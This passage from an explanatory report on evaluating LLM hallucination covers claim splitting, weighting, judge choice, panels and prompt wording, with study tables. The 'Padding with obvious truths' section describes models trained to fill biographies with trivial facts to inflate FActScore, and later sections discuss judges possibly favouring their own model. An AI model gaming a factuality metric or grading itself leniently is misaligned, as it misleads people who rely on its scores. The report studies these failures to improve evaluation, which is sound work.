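The scores span 11 points, but only 2.3 without PredPatt. PredPatt often produced claims that weren't in the text. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil" and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Wikipedia doesn't support such statements, so the model that wrote the biography loses points for PredPatt's mistakes. The finest method produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but their average scores were the same.

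The choice of splitting method also changed how some models ranked. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 3.7 points with FActScore's method but trailed by 1.2 with PredPatt. Alpaca 65B led InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, by 3.3 points with FActScore's method but trailed by 0.4 with WiCE. The second reversal may be due more to scoring than to splitting, because FActScore penalises short responses and WiCE split a typical Alpaca biography into only 11 claims, compared with 17 for InstructGPT.

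In principle, the way a response is split into claims affects a per-response error rate less than a per-claim rate, because a false detail makes the response wrong whichever claim contains it. But a judge that checks more claims has more chances to flag a true one by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of true claims, independently of one another, it will flag 18% of error-free responses split into 20 claims and 36% of those split into 44.

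### Claims that are too small or too large

How a statement is split into claims also determines how much each error counts. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one statement into four overlapping claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the house is a Napoleonic museum but not one of the best, two of the four claims are wrong, whereas an evaluator who keeps the statement whole counts one wrong claim out of one.

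*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If an evaluator treats this as one claim, a wrong year makes all of it wrong. But a smaller claim, such as "France has a population of 64.5 million", loses context, so a judge may compare it with a figure that includes the overseas departments and reject it even though the original sentence was right.

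The TriQua method checks the population together with its date and exclusion but scores the three parts separately. In its tests on open-ended prompts, OpenAI keeps the context by giving the grader the full response along with each batch of ten claims. A judge can also assess a response as a whole.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with VeriScore and RefChecker, which splits text into three-part statements such as "France, located in, Europe". When all three used the largest Qwen3.5 model to score 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 points, RefChecker's by 8.5 and VeriScore's by 9.0. The gaps between the methods are small, and the comparison may favour TriQua and RefChecker because the human scores, like theirs, came from small claims.

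Other recent checks suggest that language models now split text into claims fairly reliably. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a manual review of 410 claims from 15 responses. Only one claim misrepresented its response, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which introduces a checker for veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting them changed the scores of the 120 passages by an average of only 0.006.

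The remaining errors can still bias a rate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a splitter didn't break up a statement with several parts, the checker tended to accept the whole statement even if the evidence supported only some of the parts. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warns that a splitter may even correct a mistake. If a biography gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the splitter writes the right one, the claim passes and the error isn't counted.

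Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with the original sentence and discarding any that don't match. This would catch the corrected birth date, but the count would still omit the model's error. To find such errors and omissions, the evaluator also has to check whether the claims together cover the whole text, one of the measures Huang proposes.

### True claims about the wrong person

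Even if claims are split and checked perfectly, a response made up entirely of true claims can be false as a whole. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia, and supplied five retrieved passages that could be about different people. Llama-13b wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. Every claim in the biography has support on one page or the other, so its FActScore is 100%.

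Chiang and Lee therefore grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, and checked each group against a single person's page. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

| Model | Each claim checked separately | Claims about one person checked together |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

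Llama scores higher than Tulu when annotators check each claim separately, but lower when they check the claims together. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully but was worse at telling apart people who share a name. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous names, so checking claims together would lower scores less for ordinary names.

Checking claims separately can also miss false connections between them. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one does not cause the other. Grouping claims by person would not catch this error.

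### Padding with obvious truths

Adding statements that are almost certain to be true can also lower a model's error rate by claim. If 5 of the 25 claims in a response are wrong, the rate is 20%, and adding 25 such statements halves it to 10%. The rate by response doesn't change, because the response still contains an error.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an extreme case of this in *CORE*. They trained small models to write biographies full of obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person, or to repeat one easy fact in different words. They then scored the biographies using FActScore, with and without their own filter, which removes claims that repeat or imply one another and favours specific claims over those that could be assumed about anyone.

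| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, easily outscores Mistral's ordinary biographies. Jiang and colleagues trained the models to produce this padding, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is in normal use, but it does show what a developer could get by training a model to maximise FActScore. SAFE's recall term offers little protection against padding, because trivial claims also count towards *K*.

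### Giving important claims more weight

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong answer to the user's question counts no more than a wrong minor detail. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions, then rewrote every answer to make its most important fact wrong. One rewritten answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache.

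The researchers also had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important for answering the question. These are the results for questions with a single correct answer:

| Measure | Original answers | Key fact made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All claims supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Responses with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% |

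FActScore drops by only 6 points because these answers contain about 22 claims, so one wrong claim lowers the score by about 4.5 points. Only four or five of the claims are vital, so one error among them lowers a score based on vital claims alone by more than 20 points.

The last row has the largest difference, but 45% of its original answers already had an unsupported vital claim. Some of these may be false alarms, as the researchers note that poor reference documents can cause true claims to fail. GPT-4o both chose the facts to change and labelled the important claims, which probably makes the changes easier to detect than ordinary errors.

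Weighting is harder for open-ended requests. There is no general way to decide whether a person's birthplace matters more in a biography than their occupation. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims as vital in a typical open-ended response, and making the key fact wrong lowered the share of supported vital claims by only 7 percentage points. Wanner and colleagues leave open how much more a vital claim should count than a minor one.

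In medicine or law, an evaluator could weight each claim by the harm an error would cause. VetScore similarly weights claims by risk.

### Matching the unit to the decision

Counting by claim suits work in which people use or check statements one at a time. Suppose a researcher needs 240 facts and has to correct the wrong ones. Model A makes 30 claims per response and gets 2% of them wrong, so it supplies the facts in 8 responses with about 5 errors. Model B makes 8 claims per response and gets 4% wrong, so it takes 30 responses and makes about 10 errors. Model A is the better choice, although its responses are more likely to contain an error.

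Counting by response makes more sense if one error can spoil the whole response, or if nobody will check it before someone relies on it. Court filings and automatic replies to customers are examples. If errors are independent, 45.5% of model A's replies contain an error, compared with 27.9% of model B's. For most such uses, the evaluator should count only serious errors, as OpenAI does, so that a wrong middle initial doesn't count as much as a wrong drug dose. The evaluator should also publish the rule for what makes an error serious.

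The company may also be able to change how much the model writes. If model A gave 8 claims per response and its error rate stayed at 2%, 14.9% of its responses would contain an error, about half of model B's share. The real figure could be lower if shortening a response mostly removes the less accurate claims near the end. The company can test this by asking both models for answers of the same length, then counting errors by claim and by response.

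## Choosing the judge

After settling the questions, the evidence and the unit, the evaluator has to choose a judge. A judge can be anything from a program that counts matching words to a team of people, and each kind tends to make its own mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucination rates from 4.5% to 39% on the same 200 answers when only the judge was changed.

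### How each kind of judge decides

The simplest judges compare words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference answer. It then calculates how much of each text the series covers and combines the two fractions into an F1 score from 0 to 1. Researchers who test question answering often treat an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the reference answer is "1889" and the Paris assistant replies, "The company completed the tower in 1889." The one matching word covers all of the reference but only a seventh of the reply, so the score is 0.25 and the correct reply counts as a hallucination. If the reference is the full sentence and the assistant changes the year to 1887, six of the seven words match, so the false reply scores 0.86 and passes.

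Similarity metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words. They handle paraphrases better, but two sentences that differ only in a date can still get a high similarity score.

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text follows from another, such as whether a claim follows from a guidebook page. Q², a related method, writes questions based on the model's answer, looks for their answers in the source and checks whether those match what the model said. Detectors such as HHEM and MiniCheck are usually small models trained on examples of supported and unsupported text. The open version of HHEM-2.1 has only 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so running it on thousands of summaries takes little compute.

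A language model acting as judge reads the instructions, the evidence and the answer, then writes a verdict. Decision models, a newer type of judge, choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote.

Researchers check all of these automatic judges against human annotators, who are slow and expensive and don't always agree. Annotators agree well when comparing a short answer with a reference, but Bao and colleagues' annotators agreed much less on borderline summaries. An automatic judge cannot match every annotator when the annotators disagree.

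### Replacing word overlap

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how a poor judge can mislead researchers who are trying to reduce hallucination. It re-examines methods that use signs of a model's uncertainty to predict whether its answer is hallucinated. Testing these methods requires knowing which answers are actually wrong, and many researchers had used ROUGE to decide.

Three people checked 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to real Google search questions. They agreed well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.80. ROUGE-L and a language model, GPT-4o mini, each flagged 96% of the wrong answers, but 60% of ROUGE-L's flags were false alarms, against 26% of the language model's. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two judges disagreed, so both would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers.

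The table shows how six prediction methods scored on Mistral's answers to these questions under each judge, with ranks in brackets. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Prediction method | Judged by ROUGE-L | Judged by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 (1) | 0.678 (2) |
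| Eigenscore | 0.873 (2) | 0.669 (3) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (3) | 0.584 (5) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (4) | 0.729 (1) |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 (5) | 0.645 (4) |
| LogDet | 0.628 (6) | 0.508 (6) |

Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own words, loses about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Its score drops by 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score instead of the higher one, as is usual. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, moves from fourth place to first. It also has the best average across three sets of questions for both models tested.

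The cause seems to be answer length. ROUGE gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, so a method that responds to length can predict ROUGE scores without detecting errors. Simple measures of length did about as well as some sophisticated methods. Giving the models example answers to imitate narrowed the gap between the judges, probably because the models' answers became closer in form to the references.

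The size of the effect depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the six methods had a slightly or moderately higher average score under GPT-4o mini than under ROUGE. GPT-4o mini also makes mistakes, but the human check gives good reason to trust its scores more than ROUGE's.

### Whether larger models hallucinate less

The choice of judge can also change conclusions about the models. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models hallucinate less, using 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. It applied six kinds of metrics to four datasets of factual questions and conversations based on supplied text.

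When GPT-4 was the judge, measured hallucination fell as model size increased on both datasets in this comparison. A version of BERTScore that compares the answer with the source gave some larger models worse scores. With Critic, an entailment classifier trained on conversations, measured hallucination fell with model size on one dataset and rose on the other.

Some of this conflict comes from abstentions. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. The similarity metric scored these refusals low because they have little in common with the source text, while Critic and GPT-4 scored them high.

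The paper states that only GPT-4's ratings showed a significant effect of size on both datasets. However, its table of test results also shows significant effects on both datasets for ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU (another word-overlap metric), a groundedness classifier and Q². A significant result in these tests means that size affected the scores, but not necessarily that it improved them.

Kulkarni and colleagues also compared the metrics with human labels on five sets of responses. The scale differs slightly between metrics, but chance level is about 0.5 for all of them.

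| Metric | Worst set | Best set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Combination of five metrics | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Q² | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| UniEval consistency classifier | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

GPT-4 has the best average and the smallest drop on its worst dataset. Most of the other metrics do well on some datasets and no better than chance on others, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a metric will work on another.

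Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak, and some of the agreement could wrongly suggest that the metrics worked. On two sets, the UniEval classifier and BERTScore were both right on more than 80% of the same responses, but only because they labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were hallucinated.

### Detectors against human labels

Tamber and colleagues compared trained detectors with language models on human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of hallucinations flagged) and specificity (the share of sound summaries passed). A judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

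Each detector assessed the summaries in two ways: as a whole, and claim by claim after another language model had split them up.

| Judge and unit | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, whole summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| HHEM-2.1, by claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
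| MiniCheck 7B, by claim | 74.3% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 60.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, by claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |

GPT-4o is the best judge on average but still far from perfect, and every judge in the table does worst on FaithBench when it assesses whole summaries. Bao and colleagues used HHEM-2.1 and GPT-4o, among other detectors, to choose FaithBench's difficult passages, which probably makes these two judges' whole-summary results there look worse.

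Splitting the summaries into claims did not help consistently. Four of the seven trained detectors had a higher average when judging individual claims, and three when judging whole summaries. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, but it received a different prompt for each method, which may explain part of the difference.

Human-annotated examples made a much larger difference. Tamber and colleagues' new method, FaithJudge, gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them. In the test on FaithBench, the judge saw nine annotated summaries and assessed the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, up from 68.8% with the best prompt without examples. GPT-4o rose from 65.9% to 79.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 61%, so a weak model may be unable to use the examples.

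More examples raised sensitivity considerably and lowered specificity slightly. With nine examples, o3-mini still missed 74 of the 396 clearly hallucinated summaries and flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones. The method also needs people to annotate several summaries of every article first. This is practical for a leaderboard that uses the same articles for years, but not for a product that receives new documents every day.

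Better labels also gave a better ranking. Tamber and colleagues ranked ten models by human labels, counting even mild additions as hallucinations, then counted the pairs of models that other rankings put in the opposite order. FaithJudge's ranking reversed six of the 45 pairs. Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard reversed 16, and a random order would reverse 22.5 on average. The difference in judges may not explain all ten extra reversals, because the leaderboard covers many more articles than the 75 in FaithBench.

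### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Newer judges are better, but two judges with the same accuracy can still give very different hallucination rates. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five decision models and a general language model, GPT-6 Sol. One test used 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, in which people had marked anything the source contradicted or did not support. By those labels, 35% of the answers were hallucinated.

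Three judges had nearly the same balanced accuracy. The last column shows the hallucination rate each would report, calculated from its published error rates.

| Judge | Hallucinations missed | Sound answers flagged | Balanced accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 26% |
| jev (decision model) | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 52% |

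GPT-6 Sol flags 94.1% of the hallucinated answers, which make up 35% of the total, and 28.8% of the sound ones, which make up the other 65%. It therefore flags 52% of all answers, twice the rate from pplx. Some of its false alarms may be real hallucinations that the annotators missed, since Yu found many more hallucinations when people re-annotated existing benchmark answers.

The judge jev comes closest to the human rate because its false alarms and missed hallucinations nearly cancel out, but that balance depends on how common hallucinations are. If only 5% of the answers were hallucinated and the judges' error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would be 6% with pplx, 18% with jev and 32% with GPT-6 Sol. When a model rarely hallucinates, false alarms affect the measured rate far more than missed hallucinations do.

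The best judge also depends on the type of error. GPT-6 Luna, which Liu and colleagues tested as a decision model, had the highest balanced accuracy on fabricated facts, at 82.7%, but only 64.0% on the RAGTruth answers. GPT-6 Sol did best at finding answers that contradict themselves, at 77.1%, and answers that break the user's instructions, at 78.9%. The best decision models scored about 4 points lower on self-contradictions and 8 points lower on broken instructions.

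A judge's stated confidence helps only a little in finding its mistakes. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. People who checked only the less confident verdicts would miss most of the errors.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested current judges on errors they had planted. They took questions with supporting passages and changed one important fact in the passages, such as a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games, which became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages, and the same three models then checked every answer against the original passages.

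The judges caught 78% to 91% of the answers that repeated the planted error, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answers. They caught 67% of answers that gave both the true and the false value, compared with 85% of those that gave only the false one. Judges also flagged many answers that had avoided the planted error. A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 contained some other real error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. The judges' specificity was therefore probably higher than it appeared when measured against the automatic labels.

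### Five judges and two dental coaches

DeShong and colleagues show how these differences can affect a choice between two models. They trained two small models, based on Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to give feedback to dental hygiene students. Each model responded to the same 200 fictional scenarios, and five judges received the same instructions for spotting invented or unsupported claims.

| Judge | Qwen coach | Granite coach | Gap in points (95% interval) | Flags that no other judge shared |
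|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 17.5 (9.0 to 26.5) | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 3.0 (−4.5 to 10.5) | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 3.5 (−4.0 to 11.0) | 8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 2 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 (−3.0 to 5.0) | 3 |

All five judges flagged the Qwen coach more often than the Granite coach, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's results showed a clear difference. Their agreement is weaker support for the Granite coach than five separate experiments would be, because all five judges evaluated the same answers and chance differences between those answers affected every result. A school that accepts only flag rates below 10% would approve both coaches if it used one of the judges and neither if it used any of the other four.

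GPT-6.1 Sol was the only judge to flag 29 of the Qwen coach's answers and ten of the Granite coach's. Without those flags, the gap it measured between the two coaches would fall from 17.5 points to 8. It may have found real errors that the other judges missed, or raised false alarms, more of them on the Qwen coach's answers. Nobody knows which, because no dental expert graded the answers. The Granite judge seems too lenient, because it passed many answers that at least two other judges flagged.

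The percentage of answers on which two judges agree can overstate their consistency, because some of that agreement happens by chance. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict on 80.5% of the 400 answers, most of which neither judge flagged. If each judge had flagged answers at random at its usual rate, they would have agreed on 63%. Their chance-corrected agreement is therefore (80.5 − 63) ÷ (100 − 63), or about 0.47.

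### Which conclusions survive a change of judge

Some conclusions hold up well even when individual verdicts do not. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 methods of estimating uncertainty, of the kind that *The Illusion of Progress* re-examined. They ran the methods on three small models, used Llama 3.1 70B as judge on three of their four tasks, and then repeated the grading with Qwen2.5 72B.

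The methods ranked in almost the same order under both judges. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the two judges' results ranged from 0.906 to 0.995, where 1 means an identical order. Yet on Mistral 7B's long answers, the judges agreed on only 71.86% of the verdicts.

The hallucination rates were less stable. The rates below come from counts Agnimo and colleagues published for 2,000 short factual questions per model. The rates per attempt also leave out answers the judge could not verify.

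| Model | Per question, Llama judge | Per question, Qwen judge | Per attempt, Llama judge | Per attempt, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.9% | 66.7% | 92.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.6% | 72.2% | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.3% | 79.8% | 86.2% | 85.3% |

The Qwen judge excluded more than twice as many of Llama 2 7B's answers as the other judge did, which lowered the model's rate per question by 15 points. The gap between Llama 2 7B and Mistral grew from 2 points to 13. Per attempt, Mistral did better than Llama 2 13B under one judge and worse under the other, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

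The methods kept their order because the study asked which of them best separates good answers from bad ones within one model's output. A judge's mistakes affect every method's score in the same proportion, as long as they are unrelated to what the methods measure. Suppose that a share *a* of the answers the judge flags are really hallucinated, along with a share *b* of those it passes. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

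If *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 gets 0.64. Both measured values are too low, but they still rank the two methods correctly.

ROUGE breaks the condition in this formula because its mistakes depend on length, and so do some of the methods it was used to compare. Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. If one model writes longer answers, abstains more often or adds more background, a judge that handles these features badly will make more mistakes on that model. Agnimo and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that researchers can use an imperfect judge to compare detection methods, but much weaker evidence that they can use one to compare the hallucination rates of two models. The two judges were also similar in kind and size, so switching to a very different judge could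 have a larger effect.

### Judges that grade their own model

Evaluators often worry that a language model will rate its own answers too highly, a bias called self-preference. Earlier research found this bias in ratings of overall quality, but it is difficult to measure because a judge may give its own answers high scores either because their style is familiar or because they are better.

For each answer that repeated a planted error, Selvam and Ghosh checked whether the judge from the same model as the writer was less likely to catch the error than the other two judges. The average difference was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7, so any general tendency for judges to overlook these errors in their own model's answers is small.

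The overall figure is more informative than those for individual models, because averaging over all three models cancels out differences in the judges' general strictness. The individual figures look less reassuring. GPT was 3.8 points less likely than the other judges to catch errors in its own answers, while Gemini was 6.0 points more likely. But Gemini caught more errors in everyone's answers, and GPT caught about as many in its own answers as Grok did.

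Among answers that avoided the planted error, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh argue that this is not leniency, because the label covered only the planted error while the judges were looking for any error. However, their human review found that flags on such answers were mostly correct, so judges that flag their own model's answers less often may be missing real errors. The review was too small to settle this.

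Tamber and colleagues had three models grade one another on 511 responses each. The table gives the number of responses that each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked its own model higher than the other judges did. Gemini ranked itself second, just behind o3-mini, while the other two judges ranked it first. The models' counts for themselves differ from the average of the other two judges' counts by only −0.4 points overall. A judge's general strictness matters much more here, since o3-mini's rate is 5.7% under Gemini and 18.4% under Llama.

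DeShong and colleagues found no clear self-preference either, but their intervals for hallucination were too wide to rule out a bias of several points. Checking facts against a source probably leaves less room for this bias than rating style does. Using a judge from a different developer is still an easy precaution, especially when two models differ by only a few points.

### What panels fix

A panel can correct mistakes that only one of its members makes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. In practice, judges often find the same cases difficult. If all three always made the same mistakes, the panel would be right only 80% of the time.

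A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. With independent judges that are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the strongest.

Combining judges by majority vote has had mixed results in experiments. When Tamber and colleagues combined o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the vote had a higher balanced accuracy than any single member on three of four sets of labelled responses, by at most about 3 points. On the fourth set, o3-mini alone did better. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of three decision models beat the best of the three by about 1 point on two types of error and fell below it on the other three.

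Liu and colleagues had more success with a cascade, in which the strongest judge decides most cases and passes only its least confident ones to another judge. On the RAGTruth answers, this raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, at 1% to 3% of the cost of GPT-6 Sol. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same answers they tested on, but the gains were only slightly smaller on held-out answers. The cascade helped little or not at all with self-contradictions and broken instructions, where the weaker judges rarely corrected the strongest one.

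Including judges from several developers limits the influence of any one judge's self-preference. A panel still makes the mistakes that its members share, such as accepting a familiar fact that the source does not contain. It can also discard correct minority verdicts. A majority vote of the five dental judges would have dropped all 39 of the answers that only GPT-6.1 Sol flagged, whether or not they contained errors.

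### Matching the judge to the job

For short answers with a reference, a language model is a much better judge than word overlap. A small trained detector makes sense for a large leaderboard that needs cheap grading and the same judge for years, provided its errors on current models are known. If the documents also stay the same, paying people to annotate some answers as examples for the judge may improve it more than switching to a larger model.

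Evaluators working with private documents may need a judge that runs on their own computers. The dental study included two such judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. On six of seven measures, their rankings of answers matched those of the two commercial judges about as closely as the commercial judges' rankings matched each other. This agreement makes them reasonable candidates, but it doesn't show that any of the four judges are accurate.

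The choice of judge also depends on whether missed hallucinations or false alarms do more harm. A hospital that reviews every flagged sentence may prefer a judge like GPT-6 Sol, which misses few hallucinations, even though its false alarms give reviewers extra work. A company that automatically blocks flagged answers may prefer a judge like pplx, which raises fewer false alarms, because each one withholds a good answer from a customer.

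To compare models, an evaluator can grade the same stored answers with one strict judge and one lenient judge. If both judges rank the models the same way, that ranking is more trustworthy than the rates from either judge. If the rankings differ, people should label a random sample of each model's answers, including some on which the judges agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

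## Wording the judge's instructions

Two evaluators who use the same language model as judge may write very different prompts for it. Some differences change what counts as a hallucination. One prompt might tell the judge to flag anything the source text does not state, while another allows reasonable inferences or facts the judge already knows. Other differences change only the wording, such as replacing "factually correct" with "accurate". Only the first kind should affect the measured hallucination rate, but experiments have found that rewording also changes judges' verdicts.

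### More detailed instructions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested three levels of prompt detail on ten recent models acting as judges. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the verified solution, and decided whether the answer was correct, so the test doesn't cover faithfulness to a source.

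The minimal prompt contained little more than the task. The medium one added some guidance and four examples. The detailed prompt had 14 examples, a series of steps and stricter rules. The judge had to check the reasoning as well as the final result, and to fail an answer for a single critical error even if its result was plausible.

Each model used each prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, giving 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The effort level made no clear difference. Leniency here is the share of the judges' errors in which they passed a wrong answer. The two error counts below are calculated from the published totals.

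| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Medium | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Detailed | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed between the minimal and detailed prompts, but their leniency fell by 28.9 points. With the detailed prompt, they passed a quarter fewer wrong answers and failed three times as many right ones. They made more mistakes in total, but the two kinds nearly cancelled out, so they underestimated Gemini's error rate by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 points with the minimal prompt.

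A judge's leniency can fall without the judge catching more errors. GPT-5.6 Terra's leniency was 71% with the minimal prompt and 28% with the detailed one, but it passed 22 wrong answers with each. Its leniency fell only because it failed more right answers, 56 with the detailed prompt compared with 9 with the minimal one.

The choice of judge model mattered even more than the prompt. Averaged over all three prompts, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a leniency of 97.2% and GPT-5.6 Terra 41.1%, a gap of 56.1 points, although their accuracies were 94.1% and 95.6%. On identical answers, using Terra as the judge would give an error rate about 6 points higher. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may favour answers from its own model family. Since all the answers came from one Gemini model, the experiment can't distinguish this bias from general leniency.

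The labels are a weakness of this study. For 553 of the 600 answers, the "true" label is the verdict that at least 90% of the combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on. The researchers labelled only the other 47 by hand. A strict verdict that few judges share therefore counts as a mistake by definition. This applies to about 139 of the 226 answers that were labelled right but marked wrong under the detailed prompt, and some of those verdicts may have been correct under the prompt's stricter rules. The change in the measured rate is more reliable because it can be calculated without labels. Compared with the minimal prompt, the detailed one changed 2.5% of verdicts from right to wrong and 0.6% from wrong to right, so the share of answers marked wrong rose by 1.9 percentage points.

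### Equal accuracy when errors are rare

Two prompts, like two judges, can be equally accurate and still produce very different measured hallucination rates. This matters most for a model that seldom hallucinates. Suppose the Paris assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them hallucinated, and an evaluator tries two prompts. The judge makes 40 mistakes with each prompt, so its accuracy is 96% both times.

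| | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations passed | 32 | 8 |
| Sound answers flagged | 8 | 32 |
| Leniency | 80% | 20% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 2.6% (18 + 8) | 7.4% (42 + 32) |

The true rate is 5%. In general,

measured rate = true rate + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − 2 × leniency)

so a judge with 96% accuracy can be wrong about the rate by up to 4 points in either direction. If 400 of the answers were hallucinated, the same mistakes would produce rates of 37.6% and 42.4%. The difference is 4.8 points in both cases, but it is a minor disagreement about a poor model and almost a threefold disagreement about a good one.

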